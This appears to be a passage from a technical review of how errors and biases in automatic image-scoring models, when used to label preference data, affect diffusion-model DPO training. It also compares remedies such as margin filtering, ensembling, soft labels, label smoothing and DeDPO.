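Differences in the scoring models' accuracy don't explain the results. Shen and colleagues had volunteers judge 500 pairs of inpainted images. HPSv2 picked the image they preferred in 82 percent of pairs, PickScore and the aesthetics predictor in 80 percent, and ImageReward in 77 percent. HPSv2 was at least as accurate as the other models, yet its labels helped BrushNet much less. When a scoring model picks the best and worst of 16 candidates, most of its labels should be correct. The results probably differed more because each model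 exaggerated different features in the pairs it chose than because some labels were flipped.

### When scores rise and images get worse

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per prompt and the amount of training data. With HPSv2 as the labeller, increasing either one raised the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor. But GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages, a sign of reward hacking.

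HPSv2 can select more extreme examples of what it overrates when there are more candidates per prompt, and the generator learns to reproduce them as training continues. Labels from PickScore and the ensemble didn't cause the same decline.

HPSv2's bias may not be the only reason, because the runs had different settings. In these experiments, Shen and colleagues trained BrushNet on HPSv2's labels with a learning rate 100 times higher than for PickScore's. A higher learning rate makes the generator change more in each step, so it can overshoot more easily, but they also used a larger $\beta$, which holds the generator closer to its starting point. The ensemble's runs also used higher learning rates than PickScore's and still did well, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The runs in the table above all used the same settings, so their results don't have this problem.

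GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. It agreed with the volunteers on 86 percent of the 500 pairs, only four points more than HPSv2 did. The decline would be more certain if people had compared images from early and late in the HPSv2 run.

### Grading a generator with its own labeller

Developers often evaluate a generator with the scoring model that labelled its training data, or with a closely related one. This circular evaluation can reverse an experiment's conclusion. The following changes are for BrushNet on BrushBench in Shen and colleagues' study.

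| Labels from | Change in HPSv2 score | Change in PickScore | Change in GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | +0.31 | 0.00 | +0.5 |
| PickScore | −0.19 | +0.12 | +3.3 |

Each scoring model gives higher scores to the generator trained on its own labels. A researcher who looked only at HPSv2 scores would conclude that HPSv2's labels worked and PickScore's did harm, while one who looked only at PickScore would conclude that PickScore's labels worked and HPSv2's had no effect.

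A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. As in the earlier example of a 70 percent accurate scoring model, let quality account for 35 percent of the variation in scores and error for the rest. Suppose training raises the generator's average score by one point, with quality and error contributing in those proportions. The labeller then reports a gain of 1, although quality has risen by only 0.35. A second scoring model of the same accuracy, whose errors have a correlation of $k$ with the first model's, reports

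$$0.35 + 0.65k.$$

If the errors are unrelated, it reports the true gain of 0.35. If $k$ is 0.5, it reports 0.68, almost twice the true gain.

Many popular scoring models are related closely enough for their errors to overlap. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP-H, and HPSv3 was trained partly on the data used for each of them. Shen and colleagues suspect shared biases because FLUX.1 Fill ranked first or second on nine of twelve scoring-model measures after training on HPSv2's labels. When several of these scores rise together, they are therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the same number of independent judgements.

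Published results often evaluate a model with a scorer related to the one used in its training. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* used HPSv2 to choose its training images, and its main result is that PickScore scored its images higher than those of rival methods more than 70 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues' step-aware model was initialized from PickScore, which is also one of their four automatic measures.

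Training on human labels doesn't fully avoid the problem. Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2. PickScore rated the result above the original generator on 90 percent of test prompts, HPSv2 on 84 percent, ImageReward on 78 percent and CLIP on 65 percent. PickScore was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so both it and the generator may reflect preferences peculiar to Pick-a-Pic's users. The gap between the PickScore and CLIP results may also reflect real improvement, because CLIP measures only how well an image matches the prompt, and the training may have improved other qualities more.

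A developer can reduce the distortion by grading with a model that has a different base network and different training data. Tests with definite answers also help, such as *GenEval*, which checks whether an image contains the right objects, colours and counts. On Stable Diffusion XL, Liang and colleagues' method beat Diffusion-DPO on all four automatic measures, but it scored 55.2 on GenEval, compared with 59.6 for Diffusion-DPO and 53.4 for the original generator. The method had made the images more attractive, but they followed the prompt less well than Diffusion-DPO's, and this would not have been visible from the preference scores alone.

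Training on random labels, as Shen and colleagues did, shows how much a measure changes when the labels contain no information. Another useful check is whether training raised the labeller's own score. Training FLUX.1 Fill on CLIP's labels slightly lowered its CLIP score on both benchmarks, which suggests that the generator learned almost nothing from the labels.

Blind comparisons by people are the most direct check on whether training improved the images, and they mostly confirm that it did. Shen and colleagues had 30 volunteers compare images from the original generators with images from the final versions, which were trained on the ensemble's labels. The volunteers preferred the trained FLUX.1 Fill in 45 percent of comparisons and the original in 15 percent, and called 40 percent ties. For BrushNet, they preferred the trained version in 40 percent and the original in 17 percent.

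Human evaluations often show smaller improvements than the scores do. Stable Diffusion XL trained with Liang and colleagues' method had an average HPSv2 score 2.49 points higher than with Diffusion-DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size on every prompt would mean that 92 percent of people prefer its images. Ten people judged 300 pairs and preferred its images overall in 52.8 percent of comparisons, with ties counted separately. Counting every tie in its favor would still have left its share below 80 percent. The lead varied between prompts, which would lower the expected share somewhat, but the HPSv2 scores probably overstated the improvement.

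## Which methods limit the damage from wrong labels?

Most methods reduce the harm from random labeling errors, for example by dropping doubtful pairs or giving them less weight in training. They do little about a scoring model's consistent bias, and some make it worse. Correcting a bias requires outside information, usually human labels for a random sample of the training pairs.

### Dropping pairs with small score margins

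A scoring model is most likely to be wrong when two images have nearly equal scores, so the simplest remedy is to leave those pairs out. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces FiFA, a filter based on this idea. The paper reports that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small PickScore margins and that the two images in such a pair often differ only in style, so a different annotator might easily have chosen the other image.

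FiFA gives every pair an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring pairs:

$$f = |r(c,A) - r(c,B)| + a\,Q(c) + b\,\log\|c - c_k\|.$$

The first term is the score margin. $Q(c)$ is a mark from 0 to 10 that GPT-3.5 gives the prompt for being clear, suitably difficult and free of harmful content. In the last term, $c$ is the prompt as a vector and $c_k$ is one of its nearest neighbours among the other prompts, so unusual prompts score higher. The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the terms. FiFA also limits the number of pairs per prompt, normally to five.

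The extra terms are included because selecting pairs by large margins alone favors poor prompts. The average prompt mark was 6.81 in the full dataset and 5.71 among the pairs with the largest margins. Setting $a$ to 0.5 raised the average to 7.84.

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on less than 0.5 percent of Pick-a-Pic v2, using about 1 percent of the computing time needed for the full set. Human annotators preferred the resulting model's images 17 percent more than those from the model trained on the full set. This is strong evidence that a small, well-chosen set can beat a large one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margins, because the filter also changed the prompts.

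Humans labeled the pairs in FiFA, which uses PickScore only to choose which pairs to keep. The formula uses the absolute value of the margin, so a pair is equally likely to be kept whether or not the user's choice agrees with PickScore. Some of the labels that disagree are careless clicks that the filter should remove. In others, PickScore may be wrong, and removing those would discard evidence of its mistakes.

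With machine labels, the scoring model supplies both the label and the margin. In the earlier example of a model that is right on 70 percent of random pairs, keeping only the 10 percent of pairs with the largest margins raises the share of correct labels to about 93 percent. But error still makes up 65 percent of the average score gap, as in pairs made from the best and worst of many candidates. Margin filtering therefore removes many random flips but does not remove a bias such as overrating vivid colours. It also works less well on an in-the-wild set, where a large margin may only reflect a scoring error on an unfamiliar image.

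### Averaging several scoring models

A developer can also have several scoring models rank the images and average the ranks. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $k$. If error accounts for 65 percent of the variance in each model's scores, the error left in the average score is

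$$0.65 \times \frac{1 + (n-1)k}{n}.$$

Five models with unrelated errors would raise accuracy from 70 to about 82 percent. If $k$ is 0.5, five models would reach only 74 percent, and adding more would not raise accuracy above about 75 percent.

Now suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all the models overrate vivid colours, which people don't care about. A single model picks the more vivid image in 69 percent of random pairs. The average of five models picks it in 73 percent, because averaging cancels each model's own errors and leaves the shared one. Averaging therefore makes the labels more accurate overall but also more biased towards vivid images.

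Averaging reduces bias if the models have opposite biases, as HPSv2 and PickScore did in the inpainting study, where the ensemble's labels improved both generators. Choosing models that differ from each other therefore helps more than adding another accurate one. PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are a poor choice by this standard because they share a base network or training data.

### Soft labels

Soft labels keep some of the score margin that plain machine labels discard. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SmPO, in which PickScore relabels Pick-a-Pic v2. The higher-scoring image becomes the winner, and the score margin determines how strongly the generator trains on the pair. HPSv3's spreads have a similar purpose, but they are used in training the scoring model, not in labeling.

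They first divide all scores by the range between the highest and lowest score in the dataset. If $d$ is the winner's lead on this new scale, the soft label is $p = \sigma(d)$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\gamma(2p-1)\,h\big),$$

where $h$ is the difference between the two images' implicit rewards and $\gamma$ is a constant that they set to 10. If the scores are equal, $p$ is 0.5 and the factor in front of $h$ is zero. The loss then stays at 0.69 whatever the generator does, so the pair has no effect on training.

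Suppose, for illustration, that the scores in a dataset span 10 points. A lead of half a point gives a factor of 0.25, a lead of 2 points gives 1, as in ordinary DPO, and a lead of 4 points gives almost 2. The soft labels for these leads are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula would give 0.62, 0.88 and 0.98. Even a lead of all 10 points gives a soft label of only 0.73, so $p$ isn't a realistic estimate of how many people would prefer the winner. In practice, SmPO's soft label is a weight that reduces the influence of close pairs and increases that of clear ones.

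Lu and colleagues also changed how the noisy images are made. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to a finished image, whereas SmPO runs the generator backwards from the image to estimate the noisy stages the image would have passed through. They added the changes to Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time, and the table gives median scores.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
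| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.19 |
| With estimated noisy stages | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.78 |
| With soft labels as well | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.89 |

Soft labels account for about a quarter of the total gain in PickScore and 7 percent of the gain in HPSv2.1. These shares may also include the effect of replacing human-chosen winners with PickScore's. The rise in PickScore is weak evidence because the labels came from PickScore. The small rise in HPSv2.1 is more convincing, although the two models share a base network.

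Soft labels help with random errors, which are most common on close pairs. They can't correct a bias, because images with a feature that PickScore overrates win by larger margins and receive more weight. Lu and colleagues repeated the training with other scoring models as labellers. Labels from the aesthetics predictor gave the highest aesthetic score, 5.96, and the worst match between image and prompt, as measured by CLIP.

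### Label smoothing and its debiased form

If a developer knows roughly how often the labels are wrong, the loss itself can allow for it. Let $e$ be the flip rate and $h$ the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each label as only partly certain:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(h) - e\log\sigma(-h).$$

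Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's debiased form changes one sign and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(h) + e\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2e}.$$

Suppose the flip rate is 20 percent, everybody prefers the same image in a pair, and the generator gives that image an 80 percent probability of being preferred. With a correct label, $\sigma(h)$ is 0.8 and the ordinary DPO loss is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$. With a flipped label, the loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. For a correct label, the smoothed loss is $0.8 \times 0.22 + 0.2 \times 1.61 = 0.50$, and the debiased loss is $(0.8 \times 0.22 - 0.2 \times 1.61)/0.6 = -0.24$.

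| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Label smoothing | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Debiased | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 |

The average debiased loss is 0.22, the same as ordinary DPO would give if every label were correct. The two are also equal at any other probability, so over many similar pairs the debiased loss trains the generator as clean labels would. Ordinary DPO would level off when the generator gives the preferred image a probability of 80 percent. Label smoothing levels off earlier, at 68 percent, because it adds uncertainty to labels that are already noisy. However, it makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because no single label can push $h$ beyond 1.39. The debiased loss has no such limit and may encourage memorising.

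Both formulas assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, the scoring model picks the more vivid of two equally good images 69 percent of the time. Ordinary DPO learns this false preference at 69 percent, and label smoothing weakens it to 61 percent. The debiased loss works well against random flips, but here it amplifies the scoring model's bias, raising the preference to 82 percent, because it treats the minority of labels favouring muted images as random mistakes and compensates for them.

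Tests on language models with randomly flipped labels match the arithmetic. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts after flipping 20 percent of the preference labels. GPT-5.1 compared each method's summaries with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same labels. Label smoothing won 14 percent of comparisons and lost 36 percent, while the debiased form won 45 percent and lost 13 percent. The rest were ties.

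Pham and colleagues tested label smoothing on an image generator, using labels with a model's errors and labels with random ones. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their 5,000 FiFA pairs. People labeled a quarter of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL labeled the rest, matching people's choices about 80 percent of the time. In a second test, they replaced Qwen's labels with human ones and flipped 20 percent of those at random. Label smoothing raised the generator's PickScore from 21.49 to 21.62 with the random flips but lowered it from 21.71 to 21.64 with Qwen's labels, although the error rate was about the same.

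Ordinary DPO did better with Qwen's labels than with randomly flipped ones, so systematic errors aren't always more harmful than random errors. Qwen's mistakes may have been mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, while random flips affect clear pairs just as often.

### DeDPO: correcting machine labels with a human sample

Pham and colleagues' method, DeDPO, doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors. People label some of the pairs, and a model labels all of them. The pairs with both labels then show how the machine labels go wrong.

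Let $\ell(y,z)$ be the DPO loss on pair $y$ with label $z$, which is 1 if the label favours a given image and 0 if it favours the other. Let $g(y)$ be the machine label, $n_h$ the number of pairs with human labels, and $n_m$ the number with machine labels only. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n_h+n_m}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell\big(y,g(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \Big[\ell(y,z) - \ell\big(y,g(y)\big)\Big].$$

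The first part of the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, computed with machine labels on every pair. The second part is the average change in loss when human labels replace machine labels, measured on the pairs that have both. Adding this average corrects the first part for the whole dataset.

The DPO loss is linear in its label, so the two parts combine into a single loss with a new target for each pair. A pair without a human label keeps its machine label as the target. A pair with one gets

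$$w = g(y) + \frac{n_h+n_m}{n_h}\,\big(z - g(y)\big).$$

With 1,250 human and 3,750 machine labels, the fraction is $5{,}000/1{,}250 = 4$. If the two labels agree, the target is that label. If the machine label is 1 and the human label is 0, the target is $1 + 4(0-1) = -3$. If the machine label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target is $0 + 4(1-0) = 4$.

A target of −3 is not a valid probability, but the push on a pair is still the target minus the generator's current probability. At the start of training, when that probability is 0.5, a target of −3 pushes downwards with a strength of 3.5, seven times as hard as an ordinary label. Correcting a mistake that people catch also makes up for about three similar mistakes that nobody checked.

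The vivid-colour example shows that this works on a bias. The machine labels favour the vivid image in 69 percent of pairs, so their average is 0.69. In the quarter that people have also labelled, they choose the vivid image half the time, and the average target there is $0.69 + 4(0.50 - 0.69) = -0.07$. Over the whole set the average is

$$0.75 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times (-0.07) = 0.50,$$

which is the human preference.

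### Why the human sample must represent the whole set

DeDPO's loss is unbiased if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs. This means that its average over repeated samples equals the loss that human labels on every pair would give. The loss equals the average loss with human labels on the human-labelled pairs, plus the average loss with machine labels on all pairs, minus the average loss with machine labels on the human-labelled pairs. With random sampling, the two machine-label terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the expected loss with human labels, however bad the machine labels are.

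The errors in the machine labels don't cancel unless the pairs that people label are chosen at random. Suppose everybody prefers image $A$ in a group of pairs, people labelled a quarter of the pairs, and the machine labels are right on 90 percent of that quarter but on only 70 percent of the rest. The average target should be 1, but it is 1.3 in the human-labelled quarter and 0.7 in the rest, or 0.85 overall, so part of the error remains.

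This would happen to a developer who took human labels from Pick-a-Pic and machine labels from an in-the-wild set, since the scoring model probably makes more or different mistakes on the new images. The human sample has to come from the in-the-wild set, and Pham and colleagues recommend drawing it uniformly from the unlabelled pairs. They also considered weights that vary from pair to pair, for cases where the two parts differ, but found little benefit in their data.

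The loss is unbiased but can still be imprecise. If Qwen is wrong on 20 percent of pairs, the correction depends on the roughly 250 of the 1,250 human-labelled pairs that it mislabelled. With 98,750 machine-labelled pairs, the weight would rise from 4 to 80, and a pair labelled 1 by the machine and 0 by a human would get a target of −79. A few careless human answers could then have a large effect. The correction also doesn't remove a preference that people share with the model, such as one for attractive faces.

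Pham and colleagues also prove a theorem on how fast training approaches the best possible result. Part of the remaining error shrinks as the total number of pairs grows. The rest depends on the fourth power of the labeller's error, so halving that error cuts this part to a sixteenth. One condition is that the labeller and the generator are trained on different data. If the labeller has memorised the human-labelled pairs, its labels match the human ones there, so the correction is close to zero and the labeller's errors on other pairs remain.

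### What the DeDPO experiments found

The main experiments used 5,000 pairs from FiFA and 5,000 from HPD v2. They used human labels for a quarter of each set and Qwen's labels for the rest. The table shows the PickScore of each trained generator.

| Training labels | FiFA, SD 1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPD v2, SD 1.5 | HPD v2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, ordinary DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
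| 5,000 human, ordinary DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

The evidence for a correction comes mostly from FiFA. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, adding uncorrected machine labels gave slightly worse results than training on human labels alone, while DeDPO matched the human-only results. In the other three columns, adding uncorrected machine labels did no harm, and on HPD v2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored slightly higher than DeDPO.

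These differences are small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, DeDPO's lead of 0.20 over plain mixing in the first column means that 55 percent of people would prefer its images, and its lead of 0.03 over full human labelling means that 51 percent would. Pham and colleagues repeated the tests with 15 random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.01, so chance in generating the test images can't explain the lead of 0.20. They don't report how much the scores would vary if they retrained the generators.

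They also kept the human labels fixed at about 1,250 and added more machine-labelled pairs. The score for plain mixing fell from 21.82 with about 8,000 such pairs to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. When they enlarged the whole set from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, with a quarter always labelled by people, DeDPO did not improve, scoring 21.91 with the smallest set and 21.87 with the largest. They attribute this to the additional pairs from Pick-a-Pic being noisier than the ones FiFA had selected.

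The choice of labeller mattered less than expected in a comparison of Qwen with CLIP and self-training, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA. In self-training, the generator's own implicit reward provides the labels.

| Labeller | Ordinary DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 |
| Self-training | 21.79 | 21.84 |

The theory does not easily explain the CLIP result. CLIP's labels match people's choices only about half the time, so they contain almost no information. DeDPO with CLIP should therefore score about 21.76, as training on the human quarter alone did. It scored 21.90, above the 21.88 from 5,000 human labels. The large targets may have helped in some other way, for example by strengthening the updates from the human-labelled pairs. Training on the human quarter alone with a higher learning rate or a different $\beta$ would test this.

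Human judges have not yet compared images from these generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts from the two versions of Stable Diffusion XL trained on FiFA, one with DeDPO and the other with full human labelling. It chose the DeDPO images in about 57 percent of comparisons and the others in 27 to 31 percent. The two versions had almost the same PickScore and identical HPSv2 and aesthetic scores, so Gemini and the scoring models can't both be measuring what people would prefer.

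Pham and colleagues found that when Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen's choices depended more on the art style the prompt requested, while people often chose the more photographic image even when the prompt asked for a painting. Correcting Qwen towards human labels would therefore make the generator follow style instructions less closely, which may or may not be what the developer wants.

Pham and colleagues did not include PickScore or HPS models among the labellers because they were studying cases where few human labels exist, and scoring models are trained on hundreds of thousands. The formula would also work with PickScore's labels, as long as the human sample excludes pairs that PickScore was trained on. At the 5 cents per comparison that Karthik and colleagues assumed, 1,250 human labels would cost about $60. A developer who already plans to check the machine labels on a random sample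 of an in-the-wild set against human labels could use those human labels for the correction too.

### Correcting labels during training

Two language-model methods from 2026 try to find the wrong labels without any human sample. *PLC-DPO* uses the implicit reward that the model develops in training. For each pair it takes the labelled winner's lead in implicit reward and standardises it with a running mean and standard deviation, which gives a value $z$. Three weights then determine how the model trains on the pair:

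$$q_{\text{keep}} \propto a_1 e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_2 e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_3 e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

The constants $a$ set the starting balance between the weights, and the constants $\tau$ control how sharply the weights depend on $z$. The weights add up to 1. The keep weight applies to the ordinary DPO loss, the flip weight to the loss with the label reversed, and the tie weight to a loss that discourages any large gap. If all the constants were 1, a pair with $z = -2$ would get a flip weight of 0.96, and a pair with $z = 0$ would get three equal weights. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections, which are strongest for pairs where one weight dominates.

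One test used PLC-DPO to train a small Qwen language model on data with 30 percent of the labels flipped. In 62 percent of comparisons, a reward model preferred its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The next-best method, ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering of suspicious pairs, reached 57 percent. The test set, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts, so the figures are uncertain by about 11 points and the lead over ROPO could be due to chance. PLC-DPO is less good at estimating how many labels are wrong. In another experiment with only 5 percent of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.27, though some of this may reflect natural mistakes in the data.

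Qu and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A small network sets the weight from the implicit rewards of the two answers. The researchers train this network with a consistency test, in which they translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, and the model should still prefer the same answer. With 20 percent of labels flipped in a summarising task, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40 percent flipped in a dialogue task, the weights barely differed, averaging 0.52 for correct pairs and 0.50 for flipped pairs.

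In the summarising task at 20 percent, this method won 62 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 14 percent. Dr.DPO, which guards against the worst plausible mixture of reliable and unreliable labels, did nearly as well, winning 55 percent and losing 11 percent.

Both methods are suited to random errors. A model trained on labels that favour vivid images soon gives vivid images a higher implicit reward. PLC-DPO would then treat pairs with a muted winner as mistakes and reverse some correct labels. Its developers acknowledge that the signal can be misleading when the model in training and its frozen copy share systematic errors. A consistency test doesn't help either, since a generator biased towards vivid colours will still favour them when the prompt is reworded.

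Reweighting could correct a bias if the weights came from reliable human labels. Qu and colleagues show what the ideal weights would be. If a share $\eta$ of people prefer image $A$ and a share $q$ of the labels favour it, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of labels for } A}{\text{weight of labels for } B} = \frac{\eta/(1-\eta)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

For the vivid images, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.69, so labels for the vivid image should count 0.45 times as much as labels for the muted one. Estimating $\eta$ requires human choices, as in DeDPO. Qu and colleagues also tried learning the weights from a small set of clean labels. This worked about as well as the consistency test, but all the label errors in their experiments were random.

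There are no published results on images for either PLC-DPO or Qu and colleagues' method. Pham and colleagues tested three of the remedies first proposed for language models: label smoothing, a worst-case method of the same kind as Dr.DPO, and IPO, which gives the reward gap a fixed target. With Qwen's labels, all three scored below ordinary DPO.

Adapting PLC-DPO to image generators would also take some work, because the method depends on measuring a pair's implicit reward accurately. A language model can compute the probability of an answer directly, but a diffusion model only provides a noisy estimate from one random timestep, so a low $z$ might mean a wrong label or just an unlucky draw. The typical size of the reward also differs between early and late steps. Averaging over ten draws, as He and colleagues did when they labelled images by implicit reward, would make the estimate steadier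 but would multiply the compute needed for every training step. Standardising $z$ separately for each range of timesteps would take less compute and would at least remove the differences between early and late steps.
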